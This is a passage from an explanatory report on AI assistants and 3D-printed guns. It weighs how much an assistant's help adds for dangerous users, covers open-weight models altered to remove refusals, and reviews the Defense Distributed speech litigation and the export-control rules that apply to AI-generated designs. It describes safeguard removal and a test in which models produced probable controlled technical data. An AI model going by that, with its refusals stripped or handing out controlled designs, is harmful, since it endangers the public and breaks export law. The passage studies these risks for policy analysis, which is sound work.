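The first premise is largely true of established designs. Imura reportedly used files from the internet more than a decade ago, and Landymore's description of Wilson's library suggests that the supply has since grown enormously. But the premise is false when a user asks an assistant to alter a published part, combine it with another or fit it to different equipment, because the resulting file does not exist yet and no search will find it. AI systems are also improving fastest at work such as designing from a description, so the premise may be false for more requests in the future.

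The second premise is hard to dispute, because anyone who gives up can be said not to have been determined. But teenagers, curious people and people in a crisis who have no settled plan also ask assistants about gun parts. Research on suicide has repeatedly found that modest obstacles save lives, because many people who cannot use one method do not turn to another. The comparison is limited because a printed gun takes time to make and usually needs other parts, so a sudden impulse may pass before the gun exists, whatever the assistant does. It applies better to a user who has almost finished making one.

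The third premise does not hold even for determined people, because it treats having a file as the same thing as having a working part. The Halle guns are a counterexample. Unlike a static file, an assistant can look at a photograph of a failed print, ask what happened and suggest what to try next, for as long as the user keeps asking. This kind of feedback made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests on harmless mechanisms. A testing system reported the failures in those tests, whereas someone at home would have to describe them, so the gain for a real user might be smaller.

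An assistant can also help novices follow the instructions that come with gun files, which often assume a knowledge of printers and guns that only experts have. It can explain unfamiliar terms, choose between versions and put the steps in order. Justin Wagner of Everytown, quoted by Landymore, says that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry" for people who could not legally buy a gun. Wilson expects conversations between users and AI to produce new designs much faster, according to Hawking. Both men have reasons to play up the technology's importance. Still, Wilson thought it worth building an AI to go with his company's vast library of gun files, which suggests that he doesn't think the files are enough.

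The step to the conclusion has a separate weakness. Even if an assistant added nothing to a user's abilities, sending the file could still be a crime, since New Jersey's law makes no exception for files that are available elsewhere. An assistant that helps a user who has talked about killing people may also encourage the plan, even when its technical advice is worthless. These points do not prove that refusal is always right. Refusal burdens lawful gun owners, and the less the assistant's help would add to a user's abilities, the harder that burden is to justify.

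### Open-weight models without refusals

The argument is stronger if it is based on the availability of AI systems instead of files. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter it on their own computer. Some people alter these models to stop them from refusing requests. If such a model will troubleshoot a gun part, help is as available as the files, and the objections about novices and failed prints are much weaker.

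Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that a leading hosting site listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, says altering a model once took a senior specialist, but anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. Many of the listings may be versions of the same few models, however, and a listing does not show that anyone uses the model.

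Removing a model's refusals does not give it engineering skill. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and a model that runs on a cheap laptop is much weaker. The small open model in Gong and colleagues' tests failed on most parts until it had special training. So a refusal by a leading assistant probably still deprives a user of useful help with a difficult custom part. It makes less difference to someone who wants basic advice on a common printing fault, and refusals will matter less as open models improve.

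Many users will also never look for an altered model. People tend to ask the assistant they already have open, and after a refusal they would have to find another, install it and judge whether its answers are any good. No one knows how many give up at that point, and finding out would do more to settle the dispute than another count of available models.

When someone moves to a privately run open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they ask, whereas OpenAI's systems at least flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. It would still be unwise for hosted assistants to help a little more just to keep worrying users where the company can notice them, if the help was useful. The company might miss the warning signs or, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, see them and not call the police. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre, worries most about encouragement.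 He describes altered models responding to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further.

Altered models have defenders too. Schwartz says researchers use them in cybersecurity and to catch criminals, and Hunter says police can use them to simulate attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, compares AI to a search engine and objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. His objection has some force when a company refuses a lawful request, but it does not show that a company has to supply every answer itself.

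### Small uplift across many users

The argument from availability can fail even if an assistant gives each dangerous user only a small uplift, because the assistant answers millions of people under one policy and small effects can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year ask for help with a gun they intend to use in a crime, and that the assistant raises their average chance of success from 30% to 32%. It would then help to arm 20 more people a year. The difference would be almost impossible to detect in any one case, and investigators looking at a single crime might reasonably conclude that the assistant hadn't mattered.

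A similar problem arises between companies. If five assistants all give the same help, each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would change little, because the user would go to one of the other four. Yet if all five refused, some users would fail. Assessing each company on the assumption that the others will keep helping therefore gives an uplift close to zero and misses their combined uplift. Open-weight models limit what a joint refusal could achieve, but it would still have some effect unless every user would switch to one.

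The total burden on lawful users also grows with their number. If 100,000 hobbyists and gun owners ask lawful questions each year, a blanket refusal frustrates all of them in order to hinder the thousand. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the prevented harm is and how much the lawful users lose, and nobody has good figures for the size of either group.

The balance is easiest to judge for conversion devices, because a private individual in the United States has no lawful way to make a new one. Refusing to design one deprives ordinary users of almost nothing, so even a very small uplift is enough reason to refuse. Many American adults may lawfully print the frame of an ordinary pistol, so refusing to design one is justified only if the same small uplift outweighs a real loss to people who have done nothing wrong.

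## Whether a gun file is protected speech

New Jersey's ban on sending gun files raises a constitutional problem that a company's own refusal does not. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", so if a gun file is speech, a state needs a good reason to ban it. Defense Distributed has argued in court since 2015 that its files are speech. Federal judges have ruled on parts of its cases, but none has finally decided whether the First Amendment protects the files.

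### A letter, a lawsuit and a settlement

In May 2013 the company posted plans for a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company's founder, Cody Wilson, to take them down. As von Sohsten explains in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the department regarded the plans as technical data under the ITAR, its export rules for military items. Posting them on the open internet counted as an export because foreigners could download them, so Wilson needed the government's approval first. The department later concluded that only some of the files fell under the rules, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019).

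The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued on 6 May 2015, according to *Defense Distributed Litigation*, a list of filings compiled by Blackman, one of their lawyers. The plaintiffs called the approval requirement a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. American courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after publication, partly because the public never sees what an official has blocked. A Texas judge refused the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let them post the files while the case continued.

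The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that refusal by two votes to one on 20 September 2016. A judge considering a preliminary injunction normally asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, then weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Davis (2016), writing for the majority, did not decide whether the company was likely to win and relied on the harms. If the court wrongly allowed publication, nobody could recall the files and any damage to national security would be permanent, whereas a wrongful refusal would deprive the company of its rights only until the case ended.

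The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, objected that the government was blocking lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security. She also thought the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse permission. When the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2017, another dissent criticised the majority for weighing the public interest without asking whether the government was violating the Constitution. That criticism has force, since the public has an interest in constitutional rights as well as security. The argument about irreversible harm was also weaker than it first appears, because people had already downloaded and copied the files in 2013. The Supreme Court turned down an appeal, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

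The government had won at every stage, but in mid-2018 it settled and agreed to let the company publish. According to von Sohsten, a State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. Gun-rights groups can fairly cite that advice as a sign that their argument was strong, but it was a prediction, and no judge has ruled that it was right.

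### The states' suits and the move to Commerce

Washington and a group of other states sued in Seattle days before the company planned to put the files back online. They argued mainly that the State Department had changed its policy without following the steps federal law requires. On 27 August 2018, in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington ordered the department to keep the old restrictions while the case went on. He ruled for the states in November 2019. Speech was a secondary issue throughout. In a brief supporting the states, Everytown for Gun Safety (2018) argued that downloadable guns are "purely functional" code with no expressive value for the First Amendment to protect. That phrase became central to the New Jersey ruling in 2026.

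The Trump administration had meanwhile been working on rules that would have much the same effect. Issued in January 2020, they moved most civilian firearms, and the information needed to make them, from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. On 6 March Judge Richard Jones, also in Seattle, blocked the part about files for printing guns. The rest took effect three days later, Lawfare reported.

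The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned Jones's order on 27 April 2021. According to First Amendment Watch, the issue was whether a court could review the removal of an item from the munitions list. The majority held that Congress had barred such review, and the court did not decide whether the files were speech. The decision took effect on 26 May, and control of the files then passed to Commerce (State Department, 2021). Commerce has its own rules on posting printable gun files, so Courthouse News was only partly right when it reported that the ruling would lift restrictions on exporting the designs.

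### Where "code is speech" comes from

People who say code is speech usually rely on three older cases. The first two began when the government's export rules kept professors from publishing encryption programs.

Both cases depend on a distinction between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, such as Python. Software then translates it into object code, which a computer can run but few people can follow.

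In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. They noted that cryptographers state their ideas precisely in code and review one another's work by reading it. The dissenting judge compared encryption code to a tool for encrypting messages, even if a professor also teaches with it. The majority gave no opinion on object code. The court then agreed to rehear the case, withdrew the decision and never issued a replacement, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

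The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it, much as musicians do in scores that most people cannot read. A court considers what the program can do only when deciding whether the restriction is justified. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny for that decision, which requires the government to show that a law serves an important interest other than suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met this test.

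The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned a publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit held that protection depends on who receives the communication. Commands to a computer are never protected speech, what a program conveys to an ordinary user sometimes is, and code that one programmer sends to another is speech, whether it is source code or object code. Corley still lost, because the copyright law he had broken targeted what the program did and passed intermediate scrutiny.

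The cases therefore give code less protection than the slogan "code is speech" implies. No appeals court in these cases issued a lasting ruling that let someone publish code against the government's wishes. *Junger* helps Defense Distributed most, but even there the professor won only the right to make the government justify its rules.

### The New Jersey case

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, the state passed the law that makes it a crime to distribute gun files to unlicensed people.

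The company had sued in Texas over the attorney general's threat and later filed a second suit in New Jersey. Judges then disagreed for years about where the dispute should be heard. A Texas judge transferred the claims against the attorney general to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that he should not have done so, but the New Jersey court declined to send them back. In September 2023, the New Jersey court dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had not said enough about what the files were. It explained what further information it needed and let them amend the complaint, but they appealed instead.

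On 12 February 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal. In her opinion for the court, Krause distinguished coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, from protection, which is whether it defeats a particular restriction. A plaintiff can win on coverage and still lose the case, because a government may regulate some covered speech, such as some threats and advertisements.

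The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not automatically do so. Someone who claims coverage must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. Krause thought *Junger*'s comparison with music failed because playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas some code just makes a machine do something. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery but is still not speech.

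Her comparison with maps is more useful for build files. Courts have treated a book about mushrooms as expression and an aeronautical chart as something closer to a compass. Both contain information, but a pilot relies on the chart as a tool. A CAD file for a bracket resembles the chart when someone prints it without looking at it, and perhaps the book when an engineering student uses it to study how the bracket works.

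To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court in the Third Circuit now has to consider:

1. the code's technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how the person who writes or uses it interacts with it;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or do both;
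5. what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not say how much weight each consideration carries, so publishers have to guess how a judge would combine them. Judge O'Connor made the same complaint about ATF's eight factors for unfinished frames. The comparison is limited, because ATF's factors help to define a crime, while Krause's determine whether a constitutional defence is available. But someone deciding whether to share a file has to make a similar guess under either test.

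The plaintiffs also argued that the words "may be used" made New Jersey's law unconstitutionally vague, because one programmer can use a file that another cannot. The court rejected this, reasoning that the law covers particular kinds of files and that juries routinely decide factual questions such as whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part. If the answer is uncertain, the state has not proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Krause added that the law applies to such a file "irrespective of any other uses it may have". That remark would not help someone who sent a file for a spring that fits both a rifle and a staple gun, although the court was not considering such an innocent part.

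A separate Second Amendment claim failed because nobody had alleged that the law stopped them from printing a gun.

### What the court did not decide

The speech claim failed for two reasons. First, the plaintiffs had not shown which of their files the law would forbid. Their list included plain text files about federal gun statutes, which the law does not restrict, and files "concerning" a pistol or a magazine, which could be anything from a model to a history. Second, they had not explained how the technical files worked, who used them or what ideas they conveyed. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but the court treated that as a conclusion without supporting facts.

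The court therefore did not hold that gun files are unprotected, although AmmoLand reported that it did in the headline *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). In *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, Edwards (2026) writes that the court found "pure code" unprotected because it is not expressive, which confuses all code with purely functional code. Everytown, on the other side, also exaggerated when it claimed in the headline of its New York Law Journal opinion piece that the court found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the files. The court never reached that question. Krause observed that CAD files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, and left the matter for a case with better information.

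Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code, but making the result depend on how expressive judges find the code. Another publisher could sue with a detailed description of its files and might well establish that the First Amendment covers some of them. For now, New Jersey can enforce its law, and an AI company that sends a prohibited file to someone there cannot count on the First Amendment as a defence.

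Wilson rejects the court's description of his complaint. "We described what they did," he told Courthouse News, calling the decision a "purposeful evasion of the question". The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames legal technicalities and "perceived factual deficiencies". The court did avoid the main question, but the plaintiffs could have forced it to answer by accepting the trial judge's offer and explaining what a reader learns from each file. They probably refused deliberately, since a detailed complaint would have weakened their claim that they should not need one. The Third Circuit declined to rehear the case on 10 April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*.

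### The petition to the Supreme Court

The company and the Foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to take the case (No. 26-184). Part of Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is about whether the case belongs in Texas. If the justices took up only that question, they could send the case to a different court without ruling on speech.

The petitioners accept that their files have practical uses. They argue that anything that communicates information to people is speech, and that a court should consider its function only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They compare code with incitement and threats, which can cause serious harm but which courts treat as speech before asking what limits the Constitution allows. The petitioners say the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early, using it as a reason to demand extra proof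 before the First Amendment applies.

The petitioners describe their files as blueprints. The complaint calls the files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, because someone still needs other software, a printer, materials and judgement to make anything. The petitioners also worry that kinds of expression unfamiliar to judges will be at a disadvantage if publishers must explain a new format in expert detail before a court will consider their rights. They point out that the Supreme Court refused to put films, the internet or video games outside the First Amendment when those were new.

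The petitioners' strongest reason for the Court to hear the case is that appeals courts disagree, which is known as a circuit split. Krause discussed *Junger* at length and refused to follow its rule. The petitioners add that the Second Circuit in *Corley* and the D.C. Circuit in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) agreed with *Junger*. They also cite *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, in which a Florida judge adopted the five considerations two weeks after the ruling. The judge denied a temporary order because the plaintiff supplied too few facts.

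The split with the Sixth Circuit is real, but the wider consensus is doubtful. In *Green* the government conceded that the First Amendment covered the code, so the judges did not need to decide that question. *Corley* only partly supports that consensus, because the Second Circuit excluded commands to computers and warned that brief human involvement does not turn a program's function into speech. Someone who opens a build file and presses "print" is arguably no more involved than that. *Junger* was about source code that a professor wrote to show how computers work, so it is uncertain whether the Sixth Circuit would apply its rule from that case to a mesh that most people never read.

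New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. On 24 September, before the justices had discussed the petition, the Court asked for a response by 26 October. Such a request does not mean that the Court will take the case, since a single justice can prompt one, as Edwards notes. The Supreme Court docket showed that New Jersey obtained an extension and filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. It listed no decision in early December.

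The state has publicly defended its law on safety grounds. After the February ruling, its attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, warned in a post quoted by Courthouse News that 3D-printed guns give people, "including felons and domestic abusers", a way to avoid background checks and obtain weapons that police cannot trace. Everytown, which supported New Jersey in the Third Circuit, argued in the New York Law Journal that publishers should have to prove that their code is expressive, and that the code at issue is "predominantly if not solely" a means of making guns. The word "predominantly" weakens that argument, because the Third Circuit excluded purely functional code from First Amendment coverage. A file that is mostly a tool but also communicates something may still be covered, and the state would then have to justify its ban.

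New Jersey might succeed in defending its law by arguing, as the government did in *Corley*, that it targets what a file can do and leaves people free to write about guns. The petitioners could reply that the law singles out files about one subject, which might call for a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny. They could also argue that it is too broad because it covers engineers who only want to study a model. The petitioners want the lower courts to decide these arguments later, so a Supreme Court victory for them would probably not settle whether New Jersey may ban the files. If the Court refused to hear the case, the February ruling would remain in force in Delaware too, where the legislature has passed a similar law.

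### Four things an assistant might write

No court appears to have applied the five considerations to something an AI system wrote, so what follows is analysis, not law. An AI system has no constitutional rights, so a claim would have to rest on the company's rights as speaker or the user's rights as reader. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI that she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts come to share her doubts, the five considerations may never apply. The examples below assume that AI output can be speech.

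Suppose a user asks which printed parts count as firearms, and the assistant explains the law in prose. A printer cannot use the explanation, which is useful only for what the reader learns from it. A court would hardly need the five considerations, since they are meant for code. New Jersey's law does not apply either, given what the court said about the plaintiffs' text files on gun statutes.

A history of printed guns is also ordinary speech, and Krause gave a pistol's history as an example of what the law would not cover. But calling a text a history does not protect whatever it contains. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let families sue the publisher of a murder manual that a killer had followed, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had meant to help criminals. Prose can lose its protection if it gives detailed help with a crime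 and the publisher intends it to do so. Protection would be open to question for a history that listed every dimension of a working part, but not for one about inventors and court cases.

**Commented CAD code** is the hardest of the four. An assistant might write a short program that models a gun part, with notes explaining each step. People can read it, the notes convey ideas about design, and a student might learn from it without printing anything. Those facts favour coverage. But the same text produces a build file when someone runs it, and a user who asked only for something to print may never read the notes. The second and third considerations would then count against coverage, because the user would be passing commands to a machine. The notes alone should not decide coverage, or anyone could obtain it by adding a few comments to a program. A court would probably want to know why the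 user asked and what the assistant was trying to convey. Even if the First Amendment did cover the code, New Jersey could still try to justify its ban.

**Ready-to-print instructions.** G-code has the weakest claim to protection, since it consists of movements for a particular printer and a human reader can learn very little about the design from it. It resembles object code, and its purpose is to make the part. After *Corley*, the petitioners' point that someone must still load the printer and press a button seems unlikely to change this. A researcher who published the same file to show how a detection program had missed it would have a better claim, because the file would be evidence in an argument. A mesh falls between G-code and the commented program. People can see the part's shape in it, but most people who download one want to print it.

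These answers concern only what a government may punish or forbid, not how dangerous each output is.

### Why a company may refuse anyway

The First Amendment does not require an AI assistant to answer, although users sometimes tell it that it must because information is free speech. The amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts now apply it to state and local governments too, but it does not bind private companies. OpenAI or Anthropic can decline to discuss guns at all without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, just as a magazine can turn down an article. A refusal may still be unwise or unfair to a lawful gun owner.

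A government that tried to force an assistant to answer might violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be expressive. The petitioners quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's observation in that case that an algorithm may "simply implement" people's expressive choices. An AI company could argue that its rules about what an assistant will write are expressive too, though courts have not settled how far *Moody* extends to AI.

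The Constitution restricts how officials may pressure a company to refuse requests. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing or suppressing speech that the officials dislike. Defense Distributed says that in 2018 New Jersey's attorney general urged its internet providers to drop it. An AI company could agree to an official's request to stop helping with printed guns, but it could sue if the official threatened to punish it for lawful speech unless it agreed.

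## When a design is export-controlled technical data

An AI company can usually decide for itself whether to help with a part, but US export law forbids sending certain designs to foreigners without permission. The State Department's ITAR cover military items. The Commerce Department's EAR cover civil items with military uses, most civilian guns, and many less sensitive military parts. A company can break either set of rules without making a part or intending any harm.

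### The test under the ITAR

Someone who wants to share a design has to work through five questions:

1. Is the object on the US Munitions List?
2. Is the information required to design, make, repair or modify it?
3. Does an exclusion apply?
4. Would sharing the information count as an export?
5. If so, does a licence or an exemption cover it?

The Munitions List is the State Department's catalogue of military items, in 21 categories that include firearms, aircraft and spacecraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an exporter uses an item's general characteristics to pick a category, then looks for an entry that matches what the item is and does. *§ 121.1 The United States Munitions List*, in the government's online eCFR, still includes silencers and fully automatic guns, although the Commerce Department took over export controls on most civilian firearms in 2020. A silencer design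 therefore falls under the State Department's ITAR, while a design for an ordinary pistol frame falls under Commerce's EAR.

Many entries on the ITAR's list of defense articles cover any part "specially designed" for a listed item. The definition in the eCFR first covers every part for use in or with a defense article, then exempts several groups. Screws, bolts and other fasteners are exempt whatever their shape. So is a part that has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as one already in production for an item that is not on the list. The developer's intent matters only for parts that remain covered after that. Such a part can be exempt if its developer meant it for both military and civil products, or for no particular product, and has records from the time to prove it. In doubtful cases a company can ask the State Department for a ruling, though this takes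 far longer than a conversation with an AI assistant.

eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data as information required for work on a defense article at any stage from design to repair. This includes drawings, photographs, plans, written instructions, and software directly related to a defense article. The file type makes little difference, so a CAD program in a chat reply, a mesh and a sufficiently detailed paragraph can all qualify. Under the definitions reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, even a display model can be a defense article if it reveals technical data about a listed item.

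The definition excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing descriptions and information in the public domain. An assistant can explain to anyone why a sharp inside corner can make a bracket crack, because engineering courses commonly teach this. The exclusion for general principles doesn't cover how large to make the curve at that corner on a particular missile bracket, because the answer applies the principle to a listed item.

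"Public domain" here refers to how information becomes public, not to its copyright status. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, a copy of the rule, lists channels including bookshops, open subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences, but does not name websites. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* also counts websites with no access controls, which is sensible but does not bind the State Department.

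Sending technical data out of the country is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. If a French engineer in Chicago reads controlled data on a screen, the law treats that as an export to France. The ITAR also count every citizenship the person has ever held, so showing the same screen to a British engineer who was once a Chinese citizen is an export to both Britain and China.

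The exporter then needs a licence unless an exemption applies. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* applies this requirement equally to conversations, drawings and emails. Its exemptions are narrow and depend on facts about the people involved. One covers data that the Defense Department has asked the exporter in writing to disclose. Another covers information on guns up to .50 calibre but excludes detailed design and manufacturing information, so it might cover cleaning instructions for a silencer but not a build file. Almost none of the exemptions apply to exports to China and other proscribed countries. Disclosure to an anonymous chat user is unlikely to qualify for any of them.

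### How the EAR differ

The EAR involve similar questions about a different list, the Commerce Control List. An item on neither list is classed as EAR99 and needs a licence only for certain countries, users or uses. Most things that people print at home are EAR99. Even for listed items, whether the exporter needs a licence often depends on the destination. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the EAR offer several ways to export to allies without a licence, while the ITAR require authorisation for almost any release of technical data to a foreign person.

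The EAR call controlled know-how "technology". Many entries on the control list cover only the technology "required" for an item, which the EAR define as the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. If Commerce controls a turbine part because it withstands great heat, the layout of its cooling passages might qualify, while the spacing of its bolt holes might not. The ITAR also use the word "required" but do not define it, so an exporter has less basis for treating the sensitive features of a military drawing separately from the rest.

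The EAR defines "specially designed" much as the ITAR does, but it also excludes a part that matches one in production for a product that Commerce controls only on anti-terrorism grounds. That is the lightest kind of listing, and it applies to most civil aircraft. The EAR's tests for deemed exports and public information are looser as well. For deemed exports, the EAR counts only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and its exclusion for "published" information expressly includes public websites.

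Gun files are an exception to that exclusion. Under 15 CFR 734.7(c), a file for producing a firearm, frame or receiver that Commerce controls stays subject to the EAR even after someone has posted it online, if it is in an electronic format ready for use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The rule gives AMF and G-code as examples. AMF is a mesh format that still needs slicing before it can be printed, so a file can evidently be "ready" even if a routine step remains. An editable CAD model meets the definition less clearly. The rule matters when an assistant finds a posted gun file and passes it on. It makes no difference when the assistant writes a new file for one user, because that file is unpublished and the exclusion never applied to it.

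### One bracket, several legal outcomes

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to design a lightweight bracket to hold an electronics box in an airliner. The airliner is not on the Munitions List, so the bracket falls under the EAR, which usually controls civil aircraft parts of this kind lightly. The engineer's company could send the design to most countries without a licence, though not to Iran or Russia.

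Another engineer wants a bracket of the same shape for the F-35, a military aircraft whose specially designed parts are covered by the Munitions List. The definition of "specially designed" initially covers the bracket because it is for use in a defense article, but may then exclude it. If the airliner bracket is in production and the F-35 bracket has the same function, performance, form and fit, the F-35 bracket is not "specially designed" and can stay under the lighter controls. A part used on a fighter is therefore not always a military item.

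A different metal can reverse the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs the EAR, defines form to include an item's material and material properties as well as its measured shape. A bracket in a tougher alloy that nobody uses on civil aircraft may therefore have no civil equivalent, and its design would be technical data. The result could also reverse if the airliner bracket has never gone beyond a drawing, because the release depends on production. An STL file records neither the alloy nor whether a factory has ever made the part, so one engineer could need a licence to email a file to Germany when another engineer with an identical file would not.

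If the aircraft were an older military transport, the same bracket would probably fall under the EAR's 600 series entries. These cover military parts that the State Department has transferred to the Commerce Department, and most of them need a licence for every country except Canada. The engineer's questions can be sensitive even when the bracket is not, because an assistant needs the bracket's loads and the position of its mounting points to design it, and on a fighter those figures may be technical data about the aircraft.

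The third engineer uploads a drawing marked as export-controlled and asks for a lighter version. The marking is strong evidence but not proof, since companies mark some documents out of caution and forget to mark others. Contractors also misread the labels. TrustedSec's *CUI and Export Controls* describes a common but mistaken belief that all "controlled unclassified information", a US government label for sensitive material, must stay with US persons. If the marking is correct, information for modifying the part is also technical data, and an existing authorisation may not cover the new version. The ITAR exempt revised copies of data that the same recipient is already authorised to receive, but only if the changes are purely editorial, and making a bracket lighter is an engineering change.

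An engineer who uploads a controlled drawing may violate export rules before the assistant replies. If the AI company's servers are abroad, or foreign staff can read the conversation, the upload may count as an export. Under the ITAR, a properly encrypted transfer is not an export, but this exclusion no longer applies once the drawing is decrypted for the model to process.

### The 3D Systems settlements

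The Bureau of Industry and Security penalized 3D Systems, a 3D-printing company in South Carolina, for emailing customers' drawings to China. The company owned Quickparts, which made parts to order. When American customers sent in drawings and asked for a price, Quickparts forwarded the drawings to its office in Guangzhou, where staff worked out the quote. In its order, the bureau treated those emails as exports, even though the company sent them only to get a price.

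The drawings covered military electronics and spacecraft, and the customers did not know where the drawings had been sent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company* (2023). The company also kept copies of employees' emails on a server in Germany, which led to further violations, and shipped controlled metal powder to China. The agencies learned of the emails because a defence contractor noticed that a quotation mentioned manufacture in Asia.

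On 27 February 2023 the company settled with three departments:

| Department | Findings or allegations | Payment | Required remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 19 EAR violations, which the company admitted | $2.78 million | Outside consultant, two audits, three years' probation |
| State | 132 alleged ITAR violations | $20 million, half of it suspended for spending on compliance | Outside compliance officer, two external audits, a 36-month agreement |
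| Justice | Alleged false claims on NASA and Defense Department contracts | $2.27 million, rising to $4.54 million if the company underpaid the other two | None announced |

The State Department alleged that the company sent technical data to Germany and Taiwan as well as China, and gave it to foreign employees (U.S. Department of State, 2023). The department did not bar the company from defence trade, partly because the company had cooperated and sold the business responsible. The Justice Department's claims remain allegations (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, *3D Printing Company to Pay Up to $4.54 Million*).

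The company's conduct was worse than an honest mistake. BIS sent it a warning letter in April 2017, according to the newsletter WTTL, and Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports the State Department's charge that illegal exports continued after the company had discovered them. An AI company that committed the same violation unknowingly could expect gentler treatment. But the basic violation was routine, because the company moved customers' drawings through its ordinary systems without checking what they were, much as a chat assistant does with an upload.

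### When the assistant writes the design

Quickparts passed on drawings made by other people. An assistant may write the design itself, and neither set of regulations mentions this. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security in December 2025, argues that the rules apply anyway. It comes from the Law Reform Institute, a policy group whose president, Tim Schnabel, and head of AI policy, Joe Khawam, used to be State Department lawyers. The argument rests on four claims: the legal definitions depend on what information contains, not on who produced it; leading models can produce controlled information; the exclusions for public information do not always cover the result; and the company that runs the assistant is probably the exporter. If all four are true, AI companies may already be breaking export law when their assistants answer foreigners'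 technical questions. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

The definition of technical data supports the claim about content because it doesn't mention an author. A correct drawing of a guidance system is equally useful to a foreign engineer whether a person or a model drew it. The claim is weaker when the answer is wrong. If an assistant invents a dimension that would make the part fail, it is hard to see how that dimension is "required" to make anything, though an agency could reply that the rest of the drawing still helps. Language models sometimes produce designs that look right but aren't, so courts would probably have to address this question eventually.

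The Institute tested whether models from four leading US developers could produce controlled information in several categories of the Munitions List. It worked with an expert who used to assess for the State Department whether items belonged on the list. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced probable technical data in at least one category.

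That result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The Institute describes the exercise as a proof of concept, and its article gives no rate per question. Nobody built the items to check the answers. The Institute also withheld the categories to avoid guiding people who want controlled information, which is reasonable but prevents anyone from repeating the test. "Probable" reflects expert judgement, and the State Department has not ruled on any of the answers. The models are now at least a year old, and their successors are better at engineering, but the test cannot show whether they also handle such questions more carefully.

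### Does recombined public information stay public?

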